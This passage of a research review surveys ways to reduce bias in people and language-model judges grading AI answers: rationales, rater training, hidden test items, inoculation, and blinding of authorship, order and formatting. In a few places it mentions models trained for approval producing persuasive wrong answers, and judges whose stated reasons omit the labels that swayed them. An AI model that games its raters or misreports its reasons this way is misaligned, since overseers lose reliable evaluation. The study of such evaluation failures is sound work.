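In Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking Too Much* (1991), students who wrote down why they liked or disliked several strawberry jams gave ratings that agreed less with experts' ratings than those of students who simply tasted and rated the jams. The students who wrote reasons probably put too much weight on qualities that were easy to describe. This result is most relevant to judgments of writing quality or helpfulness, because what makes an answer factually correct, unlike what makes a jam taste good, can usually be put into words.

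### Warning people that someone will review their work

In a much larger experiment, Axt, Yang and Deshpande (2022) asked 6,292 people to choose members for an imaginary honor society (*Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination*). Each of the 64 applications listed two grade averages, an interview score and the quality of a recommendation letter, and included a photo as the irrelevant cue. Half of the applicants were slightly better qualified than the rest, and each half had equal numbers of attractive and less attractive faces.

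In one experiment, participants accepted attractive applicants too readily. Warning them that the researchers would review their work for errors left this bias unchanged in both samples, with differences of 0.03 and 0.004 standard deviations from the control group, and didn't help them tell stronger applicants from weaker ones. The warning ranked last among the six remedies tested, although nearly half of the people in a separate survey had expected it to work. However, participants didn't have to give reasons for their decisions.

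Making people wait four seconds before they could respond raised accuracy from 67.5% to 69.4% in one sample and from 66.3% to 69.1% in the other, but it did not reduce the bias towards attractive faces. Slower reading alone can therefore make a grader more accurate without narrowing the presentation gap.

Accountability also had disappointing results in a workplace. *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026) covered 3,266 managers who rated 17,149 employees at one company. The intervention did not detectably narrow the gaps between the ratings of White and racial-minority employees, even though similar wording changed decisions in an online experiment. The researchers think that neither a small sample nor inattentive managers explains the result. Because the employees' work differed, the rating gap measures bias less directly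 than the honor-society task does.

### Quoting the passage behind a verdict

None of these experiments involved grading AI answers. In the nearest test on annotation work, *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search query. In one version, workers only rated each page on a four-point scale from "Definitely Not Relevant" to "Definitely Relevant". In another, they also had to copy two or three sentences from the page that supported their choice, an excerpt researchers call a *rationale*. The gold labels came from TREC, a long-running program for evaluating search systems.

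The task without rationales slightly outperformed an earlier design by other researchers, which had reached 80 to 82% accuracy after combining several workers' judgments. Requiring an excerpt as a rationale improved the results further, even when McDonnell and colleagues counted only the verdicts. Workers who had completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds per task with the excerpt and 27 without. The difference is small, but these averages exclude beginners and anyone who gave up early. In earlier work with trusted annotators, collecting rationales had typically doubled the annotation time.

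McDonnell and colleagues suggest that requiring raters to support their verdicts with an excerpt discourages careless work. Workers are paid per task, so clicking at random pays well, but finding a believable excerpt for a random verdict takes about as much effort as judging honestly. If that is the main reason for the improvement, a developer whose raters already try hard should expect a smaller benefit.

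Quality rose again, with the same number of workers and at the same cost, when a second worker checked the first worker's verdict and excerpt and could correct the verdict. Discarding judgments whose excerpts overlapped little with other workers' excerpts also helped. That filter could be risky with answers from a model trained for approval, because a persuasive but false passage might lead many raters to quote the same sentences, and their agreement would then look like accuracy.

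The excerpts would also have been useful in the gold labels. In a pilot, the workers agreed with one another and with one of the researchers, who had judged the pages separately, but not with TREC's labels. Those labels came without reasons, so the team never found out why they differed, and it used a different TREC collection for the main study.

*Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, a longer article by the same team (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues), again reports more reliable judgments when raters give rationales, based on over 10,000 judgments. However, relevance is easier to support with a quotation than correctness is. A page of false statements about vaccines is still relevant to a search about vaccines, and GopherCite could quote Red Bull's slogan to support a false answer. A rater who copies a sentence from the answer itself shows only that they read it. Having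 to quote an independent source would at least make them look at one.

### Committing to an answer before seeing advice

Raters can also record their own verdict before they see an AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this as one of three *cognitive forcing* designs, which interrupt people's habit of accepting advice without much thought. Of the other two, one made people wait for the advice and the other made them ask for it. The 199 participants chose ingredient swaps to lower the carbohydrates in a meal, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong.

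Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's recommendation and an explanation. That result pools the three designs, so it doesn't show how much committing to an answer first contributes. The benefit was greater for participants who enjoy effortful thinking. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. Unpopularity is a serious problem for a product people can stop using, but less so for paid grading, where a developer can set the procedure and raters have to enter a verdict anyway.

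The accountability research suggests that requiring justification could make raters who have committed to a wrong verdict reject good advice, because people tend to defend positions they have already taken. An experimenter would need to count the correct advice that raters rejected as well as the wrong advice they followed, since the rate of over-reliance covers only the wrong advice.

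## Studies of rater training, hidden test items and advance warnings

Asking raters for reasons does little good if they can't recognize a correct answer. A developer can train them before they start, check their work along the way with hidden test questions, and warn them about misleading techniques. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from studies of performance reviews, school essays and news headlines.

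### Frame-of-reference training

In *frame-of-reference training*, a trainer explains what each score means and shows examples of work at each level. Raters then score practice examples, compare their scores with targets set by experts, and discuss the differences until they share a standard. An older method, rater error training, warned raters about bad habits such as giving everyone high scores. Studies up to the mid-1980s found that it reduced those habits but had almost no effect on accuracy.

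Frame-of-reference training has a better record. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) pooled the early experiments and found that the training raised accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations on average. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) covered more than four times as many studies and found a gain of about 0.5 standard deviations, enough to make the average trained rater more accurate than roughly 69% of untrained ones.

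In frame-of-reference training, practice with feedback may matter more than the training content. An experiment reported in *Rater training* tested the parts separately and used a more demanding control group than earlier studies. Practice ratings and feedback made raters more accurate, while the training content only made them agree more with one another. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot-tying, and the training had no significant effect.

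Most of this research measures accuracy as closeness to experts' scores, so training can pass on the experts' own bias toward polished answers. GopherCite's developers ran a similar risk when they selected raters who agreed with them. For questions with verifiable answers, trainers can use a better standard than experts' scores. They could have raters practice on polished wrong answers and plain correct ones, so that raters who relied on presentation would repeatedly be told they were wrong, but none of these studies tested this.

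### Essays in handwriting and in print

Essay scoring is a closer parallel, because researchers measured how presentation affected scores and then tried to remove the effect through training. *Will They Think Less of My Handwritten Essay* (Farnum, Fowles and colleagues, 1992), a study at the American testing company Educational Testing Service, examined a pilot test for prospective teachers. The study is usually cited by its 1994 journal version, Powers et al. According to Education Week (1994), 32 examinees each wrote one essay by hand and one on a computer. Professionals then typed up the handwritten essays and copied out the typed ones by hand, keeping every error, and trained readers scored all the versions without knowing the study's purpose.

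Essays got higher average scores when graders saw them handwritten rather than typed, whichever way the examinee had originally written them. One suspected reason was that typed essays look shorter. In a second round, the researchers told new graders about the gap and asked them to apply the same criteria to both formats. They also double-spaced the typed essays. The gap shrank by about 25%.

That round introduced both the warning and double spacing. Russell and Tao (2004), in *Effects of Handwriting and Computer-Print on Composition Scores*, tested the spacing by itself on essays from grades 4, 8 and 10. Two raters scored each version, for a combined total of up to 20 points. Handwritten essays scored higher than single-spaced printed ones by 2.0, 2.2 and 1.4 points in the three grades, respectively. Double spacing did not consistently narrow the gap, and in grade 10 it widened it. Russell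 and Tao therefore suspected that the warning had reduced the gap in the earlier study.

Two readers who marked errors in eighth-grade essays noticed an average of 8.2 spelling mistakes in the printed versions and 4.7 in handwritten versions of the same text. In interviews, raters said they thought of print as a final draft and judged it more harshly, and some said they felt closer to a writer whose handwriting they could see.

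In a follow-up, *The Influence of Computer-Print on Rater Scores* (2004), Russell and Tao tried two remedies on another 60 eighth-grade essays: a typeface that imitates handwriting and extra training for some raters. All twelve raters had the standard three hours of training. Four of them also read about the earlier research, scored four essays in both formats and discussed why their scores differed. The trainers suggested that these four keep a mental count of errors and think about what was influencing them before they settled on a score.

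| Format | Average total, standard training | Average total, extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 15.30 | 15.07 |
| Ordinary print | 14.02 | 15.22 |
| Print in a handwriting typeface | 15.75 | Not tested |
| Print with spelling corrected | 14.83 | Not tested |

Both remedies closed the presentation gap of 1.28 points, but four of the eight raters who read the typeface complained that it was hard to read, and one admitted to scanning for "predictable features". A developer who measured only the gap would have missed these problems.

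The training result is more encouraging, but it comes from only four raters. They knew which gap the researchers hoped to remove, and a rater could narrow it by adding a point to every printed essay without reading any of them better. Essays have no established correct score, so the study could not directly test whether the raters became more accurate. Agreement between raters gives a rough check, and it did not clearly improve. The correlation between two raters' totals rose from 0.67 to 0.74 for printed essays and fell from 0.74 to 0.68 for handwritten ones.

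*Does typing or handwriting exam responses make any difference?* (Lestari, 2024) reviews 47 studies of typed and handwritten exam responses. Markers generally favor the handwritten version of the same essay, but very few studies test whether training reduces this bias. Most of the research on marker bias is at least 20 years old, and markers' expectations of typed work may have changed since.

The researchers at the Educational Testing Service had expected the handwritten versions to score lower, but those versions scored higher. Warning readers against being too generous to neat print would presumably have widened the gap. A warning to people grading AI answers could backfire in the same way if it assumes the wrong bias.

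### Training people to recognize machine-written text

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) had gold labels for authorship rather than correctness. They asked crowdworkers whether a person or a language model had written each of a set of stories, news articles and recipes. Without training, the crowdworkers correctly identified GPT-3's texts and human texts 49.9% of the time, about what guessing would achieve.

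The researchers then gave three kinds of brief training to 1,170 new participants:

- written instructions that repetition and factual errors are useful clues, while grammar, spelling and style can mislead
- three practice texts, each followed by the right answer and an explanation
- three practice pairs, in which participants picked the machine's text and then got the same feedback

Accuracy was 52% with instructions, 55% with practice texts and 53% with pairs. Only the practice texts improved accuracy significantly overall, and their effect was not significant within any single type of text. The instructions, which amount to an advance warning about surface cues, had almost no effect. They were also the cheapest method. Clark and colleagues paid $1.25 for the five-text task with or without instructions, $1.75 with practice texts and $2.25 with pairs.

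The reasons raters gave changed far more than their accuracy did. In samples of 150 comments, the share of reasons about form (spelling, grammar, style) fell from 47% to 33% after practice with single texts, while the share about content rose from 25% to 50%. If half the texts were human, 55% accuracy means that raters labelled human texts as human only 10 percentage points more often than they did machine texts. Raters can therefore mention presentation less, and perhaps rely on it less, without finding a better basis for their judgments. They also became more confident: averaged over the three types of text, the share of "definitely" ratings rose from about 50% to 65%, an increase three times as large as the gain in accuracy.

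A few minutes of practice is very little training, and Clark and colleagues suggest that training qualified raters for longer might work better. Jain and colleagues' raters worked over several waves and seemed to improve with practice.

### Hidden test items

A developer can check which raters have learned from training by mixing *hidden test items*, which are answers that already have a gold label, into their queue. These items look like the rest of the queue, so raters can't make a special effort on them. The developer compares each rater's verdicts with the gold labels, then retrains or removes those who make too many mistakes and may discard their other verdicts.

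Hidden test items catch people who click at random, have misunderstood the instructions or have grown careless since the initial screening. Easy items don't catch a careful rater who is fooled only by persuasive errors, because that rater gets them all right. Clark and colleagues' screening shows the problem, although it used no hidden items. They required a good record on earlier tasks and rejected 18.6% of participants for poor explanations, such as text copied from the task. The untrained people who passed still did no better than chance at telling GPT-3's writing from human writing.

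Suppose a rater accepts 40% of persuasive wrong answers. The chance that this rater judges *n* such items without a mistake is 0.6 to the power *n*, which drops below 5% at six items. But rejecting raters for a single mistake in six items would also exclude 47% of good raters who accept only 10% of these answers. Telling the two kinds of rater apart takes more items and a rule that allows some mistakes.

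| Persuasive wrong answers in the test | Rater fails after accepting | Rater who accepts 40% fails | Rater who accepts 10% fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 or more | 95% | 47% |
| 20 | 5 or more | 95% | 4% |

Under the 20-item rule, a developer who used 15 easy items and five persuasive ones would catch the first rater only if that rater fell for all five persuasive ones, which happens 1% of the time. The test also needs some correct answers, or a rater who rejects everything will pass.

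If one answer in 20 is a hidden item, a rater has to grade 400 answers to see twenty persuasive items, which takes 20 hours at the three minutes Wen and colleagues allowed for each reading question. Persuasive items are also hard to collect, since someone has to establish that an answer that fools most raters is wrong. They go out of date too, because a model trained further against the same raters may make different kinds of errors. Removing bad raters only helps if there are good ones to keep, and a strict test might have left Wen and colleagues with almost no raters.

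### Inoculation and the dispute over it

Psychologists have tried to prepare people for persuasive errors by *inoculation*, exposing them to weakened examples of a misleading technique so that they resist stronger ones later. The best-known version is Bad News, a 15-minute online game in which the player runs a fake-news operation and gathers followers by using six techniques, including impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories.

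In the main early trial (Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2019), about 14,000 people rated five news items from 1 (not at all reliable) to 7 (very reliable) before and after playing the game. Ratings of the three fake items fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations, while ratings of the two true items changed by no more than 0.04. These results are consistent with better judgment, but the trial had no control group, and everyone rated the same five items twice.

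Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, 2023) reanalyzed this trial and four later studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game. Discrimination depends on a single cutoff, but ratings from 1 to 7 allow several, so they used the *area under the curve* (AUC), which combines them all. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen fake one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means perfect discrimination. They measured suspicion separately, on a scale from −1 (accepts everything) to 1 (rejects everything).

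| Study and group | AUC before and after | Suspicion before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019), players | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| Basol and colleagues (2020), players | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| Basol and colleagues (2020), control group | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| Maertens and colleagues (2021), first experiment, players | 0.88, 0.88 | −0.16, 0.14 |
| Basol and colleagues (2021), second study, players of Go Viral! | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.21 |
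| Basol and colleagues (2021), second study, control group | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.08, 0.11 |

Suspicion rose significantly in all four groups of players. AUC rose significantly in the 2019 trial and the Go Viral! study, but the control group in the Go Viral! study improved almost as much. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that the games do not improve discrimination when the true and fake items are comparable. They also cite Clayton and colleagues (2020), who found that a general warning about misleading posts lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Similarly, a grader who became more suspicious in general would accept fewer correct answers as well as fewer incorrect ones.

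Basol and colleagues (2021) had already answered part of this criticism, arguing that the drop in belief in true news was small and variable enough to come from the particular items chosen. The Communication Initiative, a network that summarizes research for aid and public-health workers, describes a later experiment in which Bad News players got significantly better at telling true from false. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, including Roozenbeek and van der Linden, added exercises with feedback to the games and found that discernment improved. This result is useful, but it supports a different intervention, the games plus feedback, which looks much like the practice rounds in frame-of-reference training.

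Replications of the original game support the critics. Four teams repeated the 2020 experiment with more true posts, and in all four the game lowered belief in true posts as much, or nearly as much, as in false ones. A trial in India had found that players became better at telling true headlines from false ones, but all of them saw the same set of headlines before the game and the same second set afterwards. When researchers repeated the trial with 150 Indian participants and varied which set came first, they found no significant change overall in either discrimination or suspicion.

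The game's effect on ratings also wears off. Maertens and colleagues (2021) found that players still rated fake headlines as less reliable three months later if they took regular tests in between. Without those tests, the effect was no longer significant after two months. Even where it lasted, it seems to have been mostly general suspicion, because the players' AUC had not changed in the first experiment. The table's figures for that experiment average all the tests after the game.

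## Comparisons that hide authorship, order or formatting from the grader

*Blinding* removes a surface cue before grading starts, whereas training and warnings rely on the grader to ignore it. A developer can delete the author's name, show two answers in both orders, or strip out headers and bold type. If the grader can't detect the cue, the cue can't affect the verdict, and a model trained on that grader's verdicts gains nothing by producing it.

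Blinding doesn't make the grader better at recognizing a correct answer. It also fails when the grader can infer the hidden feature from the rest of the text, and it can lower accuracy when the feature was useful evidence.

### Peer review with and without names

Reviewers know who wrote a paper in single-blind peer review but not in double-blind review. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, tested both at a computer-science conference. They split the reviewers at random into two groups and assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers from each group. Only one group saw the authors' names and institutions.

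Seeing the authors' names changed which papers reviewers scored well but had little effect on the average score (−2.07 with names and −1.90 without, on a scale from −6 to 6). The table shows how much each feature multiplied the odds of a positive score from a reviewer who saw names, among papers that blinded reviewers rated equally highly.

| Feature of the paper | Odds of a positive score multiplied by | Statistically significant |
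|---|---|---|
| Author at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | 2.10 | Yes |
| Famous author | 1.63 | Yes |
| Top-50 university | 1.58 | Yes |
| At least one female author | 0.78 | No |

Multiplying the odds of a positive score by 2.10 would raise a 25% chance to 41%. The true effect could be smaller. Reviewers bid for the papers they wanted, and those who saw names favored top universities and companies in their bids, so they may already have been keener on those papers. The adjustment for quality is also rough. Two blinded reviewers' scores for the same paper correlated at only 0.38, so some of the apparent advantage may reflect real quality that the blinded scores missed. *The role of author identities in peer review* notes that other researchers have published concerns about the experiment's design and methods.

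*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) avoided both problems by using a single manuscript and inviting reviewers without naming an author. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute, wrote the finance paper together. Reviewers who accepted then received it with one of the two names on it or with no name.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
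|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-career researcher | 101 | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Nobel laureate | 102 | 23% | 19% | 59% |

The laureate's name also made reviewers more likely to agree that the data supported the paper's conclusions, which is close to a judgment of correctness. When the invitation to review named the early-career researcher, those who accepted judged more leniently, and he was no longer at a significant disadvantage compared with anonymous review.

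The experiment shows a very large presentation gap, but it can't show which group of reviewers was right, because there is no gold label for whether the paper deserved publication. With only one paper, it also can't measure how well reviewers distinguish papers that deserve publication from those that don't.

### Anonymous marking

Teachers may also know a student from other work. Malouff, Stein and colleagues (2014), in *Preventing halo bias in grading the work of university students*, randomly assigned 159 university teachers to grade a good talk by a student, a poor talk by the same student, or no talk. All then graded the same piece of the student's written work. Teachers who had seen the good talk gave the written work significantly higher marks than those who had seen the poor talk, and teachers who had seen neither gave marks in between.

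Hiding names across a whole university had a much less visible effect. *A large-scale examination of the effectiveness of anonymous marking* (Hinton and Higson, 2017) analyzed the marks of 30,674 students at a British university that introduced anonymous marking for written exams and coursework in 2005. Oral exams can't be anonymous, so they provide a rough comparison. The table shows the estimated gaps in percentage points.

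| Gap in average marks | Written exams, before and after | Oral exams, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Black students below White students | 5.7, 5.3 | 4.9, 2.5 |
| Asian students below White students | 4.4, 2.7 | 1.8, 2.1 |
| Men below women | 3.9, 3.3 | 2.2, 2.0 |

The gap between Black and White students narrowed most in the oral exams, where examiners still knew who the students were. It is therefore hard to attribute the smaller gaps in written exams to anonymity, except perhaps the one for Asian students. But the study also doesn't show that markers were unbiased before 2005, because a gap in marks combines any bias with real differences in performance, and the students before and after the change were different people. Malouff and colleagues' design is better suited to detecting bias because every teacher graded the same work.

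### Source labels on unchanged text

To test whether hiding who or what wrote an AI answer would help graders, experimenters can keep the text the same and change the label. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 news comments on a five-point scale. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as treating a tradition as proof that a practice is safe. People wrote all of the comments with AI assistance, but each participant saw one of four labels or no label.

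| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Sound comments averaged 3.84, with little difference between labels. People rated sound comments about 1.4 points higher than fallacious ones when there was no label, but only about 0.5 points higher when the comments were labeled "human". Hiding that label would make these graders much better at telling good reasoning from bad, while hiding an "AI" label would help very little.

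Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found no significant difference in ratings between any two labels. The labels swayed the models less than they swayed people, but that did not make the models better graders. GPT-5.2 rated sound comments only 0.7 points above fallacious ones, half the difference in ratings by people who saw no label.

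Other judges do respond to labels. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of human-written answers to everyday factual questions. They labeled the two answers differently, recorded the verdicts, then swapped the labels and asked again. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when its label named a human expert and the other answer's source was "unknown", but 44% when the labels were swapped. Dates had a larger effect. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was dated 2025 and the other 1950, but 42% when the dates were swapped. Differences between "human" and "LLM" labels were only 4 to 6 points on these questions, which could be noise with 100 pairs, but reached 16 and 22 points on short stories.

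The judges had to give a reason for each verdict, and none of the reasons mentioned a label, so a developer reading them would have found no sign of the problem. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with six judges, found that two open models did mention the dates, in 46% and 57% of their reasons on the factual questions. Swapping the dates still shifted those judges' choices by 37 and 32 points. Some of this shift may be reasonable, because a date can be fair evidence when knowledge has changed since 1950. That reason doesn't apply to stories, where Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points.

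One possible reason for the conflict with Nahar and colleagues' result is that their models rated one comment at a time, whereas these judges compared two answers with contrasting labels. These judges were also mostly older models. Neither explanation is enough, because Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found label effects in ten recent judges that rated one item at a time. Each item was a set of 20 story ingredients that a model had picked from a list of 200. Judges gave an average of 4.9 out of 7 when the label was "your own selection" and 4.5 when it was "another language model", regardless of who had made the selection. No choice of story ingredients is correct, whereas a fallacy can be found in the text, so judges may rely on labels mainly when the content doesn't determine the answer.

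People who know which model they are using also judge it partly by its reputation. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people do three tasks with a GPT or Claude model after reading a description that was accurate, too flattering or not flattering enough. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5. Before starting, people who read the flattering description rated the model's intelligence at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.8 for those who read the unflattering one. After they used the model, the gap was smaller but still present.

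GPT-5's scores for the quality of people's work depended on which model they had actually used, not on how it was described. The change in people's ratings of the model was unrelated to that quality. It followed how well the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it. Although people were rating a whole model rather than single answers, these results are a good reason to hide model names from raters.

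### Judges that favor their own model family

A language-model judge may need no label to recognize an answer from its own model family. Measuring this *self-preference* is difficult, because a judge that rates its own answers highly may simply write better answers. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated the two with human ratings. Their model of a judge's score is, in simplified form:

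judge's score = judge's leniency + sensitivity × human score + bonus for own answers + bonus for own family

Suppose the sensitivity is 0.8, the bonus for own answers is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. An answer that people rate at 0.5 then gets 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if an unrelated model did. The researchers fitted the equation to nine judges' scores for 5,364 answers, each also rated by three trained people. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a bonus to their own answers and to those of related models. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The estimates depend on the human ratings, however. If people overlook a real strength that the judge notices, the credit the judge gives for it shows up as favoritism.

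Chae and colleagues found no such bonus when they removed the labels. Seven of their ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections, and Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points. But nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After they adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the average bonus was 0.003 points. The selections contained no prose by the models, so the result can't rule out a preference for a familiar writing style. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes roughly 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about hard questions. On a set of math problems, its correction reduced Qwen 2.5 7B's measured self-preference from 46.6% to 18.9%, and the remaining preference was still significant.

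*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) focuses on the harmful cases, in which the judge's own answer is wrong and the competitor's is right. The study used multiple-choice questions about long passages, so each answer had a gold label. Judges favored their own wrong answers more often when they could identify those answers as their own (a correlation of 0.63).

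The researchers then tried to disguise the judge's own answer by replacing two of its words with synonyms. The judges recognized their own answers less often and chose the competitor's correct answer more often. Human raters found the original and edited versions equal in quality in a check of 500 examples, and the edits had much less effect when a judge was comparing two other models' answers. Both findings suggest that the judges' choices didn't change because the synonyms made the answers worse.

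In a more thorough disguise, the judge paraphrased the competitor's answer so that both answers were in its own style, but it then recognized its own answer more often and favored it more. Mahbub and Feng conclude that when the answers no longer differ in style, the judge picks the one it agrees with. Blinding can't remove that preference, because a judge is likely to accept a mistake it would make itself, whoever wrote the answer.

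### Asking in both orders

In a pairwise comparison, the grader has to see one answer first. A developer can't hide the order, but can cancel its effect by asking twice:

1. Show the judge the question, answer A and then answer B, and record which one it picks.
2. In a separate request, show the same question with B first and A second.
3. Convert both verdicts from positions to answers, since "the first one" now means B.
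4. If both verdicts name the same answer, count a win for it. If they disagree, count a tie, which is usually worth half a win to each side.

A hypothetical judge picks A in 70 of 100 comparisons when A comes first and in 50 when A comes second. If its verdicts differ between the two orders only because it favors the first answer, A wins 50 comparisons in both orders, B wins 30, and 20 are ties. A's score is 60% if each tie counts as half a win, but a developer who always put A first would have published 70%.

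A tie here means only that the judge couldn't choose consistently. If A is correct and B is wrong, the rule still gives B half a win. Mahbub and Feng discarded split verdicts instead, which would raise A's score in the example to 62.5% (50 of the remaining 80). Any accuracy figure then covers only the pairs on which the judge was consistent, which are probably the easier ones. Agreement between the two orders doesn't make a verdict right, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer will pick it both times.

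Asking twice doubles the number of requests. At the prices Lukassen and colleagues paid, a thousand comparisons would cost between $0.62 and $14.56. The developer can send both requests at once, so the wait doesn't have to double. But the benefit has become smaller. Order had little effect on Lukassen and colleagues' judges from 2026, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) found very little position bias in five judges.

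Asking once, with the order chosen at random for each pair, requires fewer verdicts than asking twice. Over many comparisons, this stops order from favoring either model, though order can still decide individual verdicts. That is acceptable for a published win rate but worse for training a reward model, where each verdict becomes a training example. Random order also makes more sense with human raters, because their verdicts are expensive and a rater who sees the same pair twice may remember the first verdict and repeat it.

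### Stripping or rewriting the formatting

Language models usually format text with Markdown, which uses symbols such as asterisks and number signs to mark bold type and headers. Four of the five judges in *Judging the Judges* strongly preferred a Markdown version to plain prose with the same content. The simplest remedy is a program that deletes the symbols before grading. It needs almost no computation, gives the same result every time, and can't accidentally correct a factual error that the grader should catch.

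Removing formatting can destroy content. In Python, two asterisks mean "to the power of", so a program that deletes Markdown's bold markers carelessly turns 2**3, which equals 8, into 23. Deleting number signs, which mark headers in Markdown, breaks Python comments, and Python code stops working if it loses its indentation. A table without its column boundaries becomes a string of numbers that the grader may match to the wrong labels. Any of these changes could lead a grader to reject a correct answer. A safer program leaves code alone and turns each table row into a sentence that repeats the column names.

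Deleting formatting symbols also leaves the wording unchanged, so the answer keeps its length, confident tone, jargon and citations. A developer can remove more of these cues by having a language model rewrite every answer in the same neutral style and telling it to keep every claim and mistake.

*RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 student math solutions that a language-model judge had misgraded by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format, keeping the students' logic. When the judge graded the rewritten versions, it was still at least two points off on 88.9% of them and matched the correct score on only 2.8%. Untidy presentation was therefore not the main reason for these failures. The judge seems to have had trouble following the students' reasoning. Because the test covered only severe failures, it is weak evidence of how much rewriting would help with ordinary answers, or how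 often it would make a correct verdict wrong. A few of the 72 scores might also have improved if the judge had regraded the original solutions.

Restyling worked better on code. Mahbub and Feng rewrote a judge's own programs in a different coding style and checked that each new version gave the same results as the original on the problem's supplied tests. Both judges they tried recognized their own programs less often and became more accurate when their own program was the worse one.

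Most text has no such tests, so a rewriter's mistakes are harder to catch. Suppose a model writes that 7 × 8 is 54 and the rewriter changes it to 56. The grader correctly accepts the new text, and the developer records a success for a model that got the answer wrong. A rewriter could also drop a "not" and make a correct answer false, or drop a "probably" and make a guess sound certain. A developer can have a program compare final answers before and after the rewrite, and have people check a sample of the rest.

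The choice of rewriter matters too, since self-preference got worse when the judge did the paraphrasing. If the answers are long, rewriting also takes more compute than asking the judge for a verdict in both orders, because the rewriter must write two full answers for each comparison, while a verdict can be a single word. Neutral text may be harder for people to read, as Russell and Tao's handwriting typeface was.

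### When the text reveals the author

Deleting an author's name doesn't help if the grader can guess it. In *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017) asked reviewers at three computer-science conferences to name an author if they thought they knew one. Between 74% and 90% of reviews contained no correct guess. When reviewers did guess, they were right 72 to 85% of the time. At the one conference that asked for details, the most common basis for a guess was the paper's topic, which careful editing can't remove. Obvious slips, such as a link to the authors' own code, were a much less common basis.

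Language models are better than people at identifying who wrote an anonymized paper. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, showed 20 researchers the titles and abstracts of machine-learning papers with five possible authors for each. The researchers ranked the true author first 11% of the time, less often than the 20% expected by chance. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, did so 42% of the time on a larger set of papers. The reviewers in Le Goues and colleagues' study guessed much more accurately than these researchers, presumably because they guessed only when they recognized something.

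Answers to the same question share a topic, which leaves a grader fewer clues to which AI wrote them, but wording and opinions remain as clues. Even choices without any wording can identify a model. Given only a selection of story ingredients, a simple program picked the right model out of Chae and colleagues' ten 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Yet the judges did not favor their own selections when these were unlabeled. Imperfect blinding may still be good enough, so a developer who finds that answers are traceable should also test whether the grader's verdicts depend on the author.

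### When the hidden feature was useful

Tomkins and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers who know the authors might make better judgments overall, because past work is evidence about new work. The chairs of one conference in Le Goues and colleagues' study recalled a couple of papers whose contribution became clearer once reviewers knew who wrote them. An author's track record is most useful when the grader can't check the content. For example, a reader who must quickly decide whether to trust an answer has good reason to prefer one from a model that is usually right.

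A developer who wants to measure how often a model is right should still hide its name. If graders accept doubtful answers because the model has a good reputation, its measured accuracy partly reflects that reputation, and a decline in the model's quality could go unnoticed. Hiding citations is different because it also removes a way to check whether the answer is correct.

Graders can also give a first verdict with the feature hidden and then see it. In the WSDM experiment, the blinded reviewers learned the authors' names before the final discussion. They changed 41 scores, while the reviewers who had known the names all along changed 32, a difference that was not significant.

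## Tests of warnings and self-review in language-model judges

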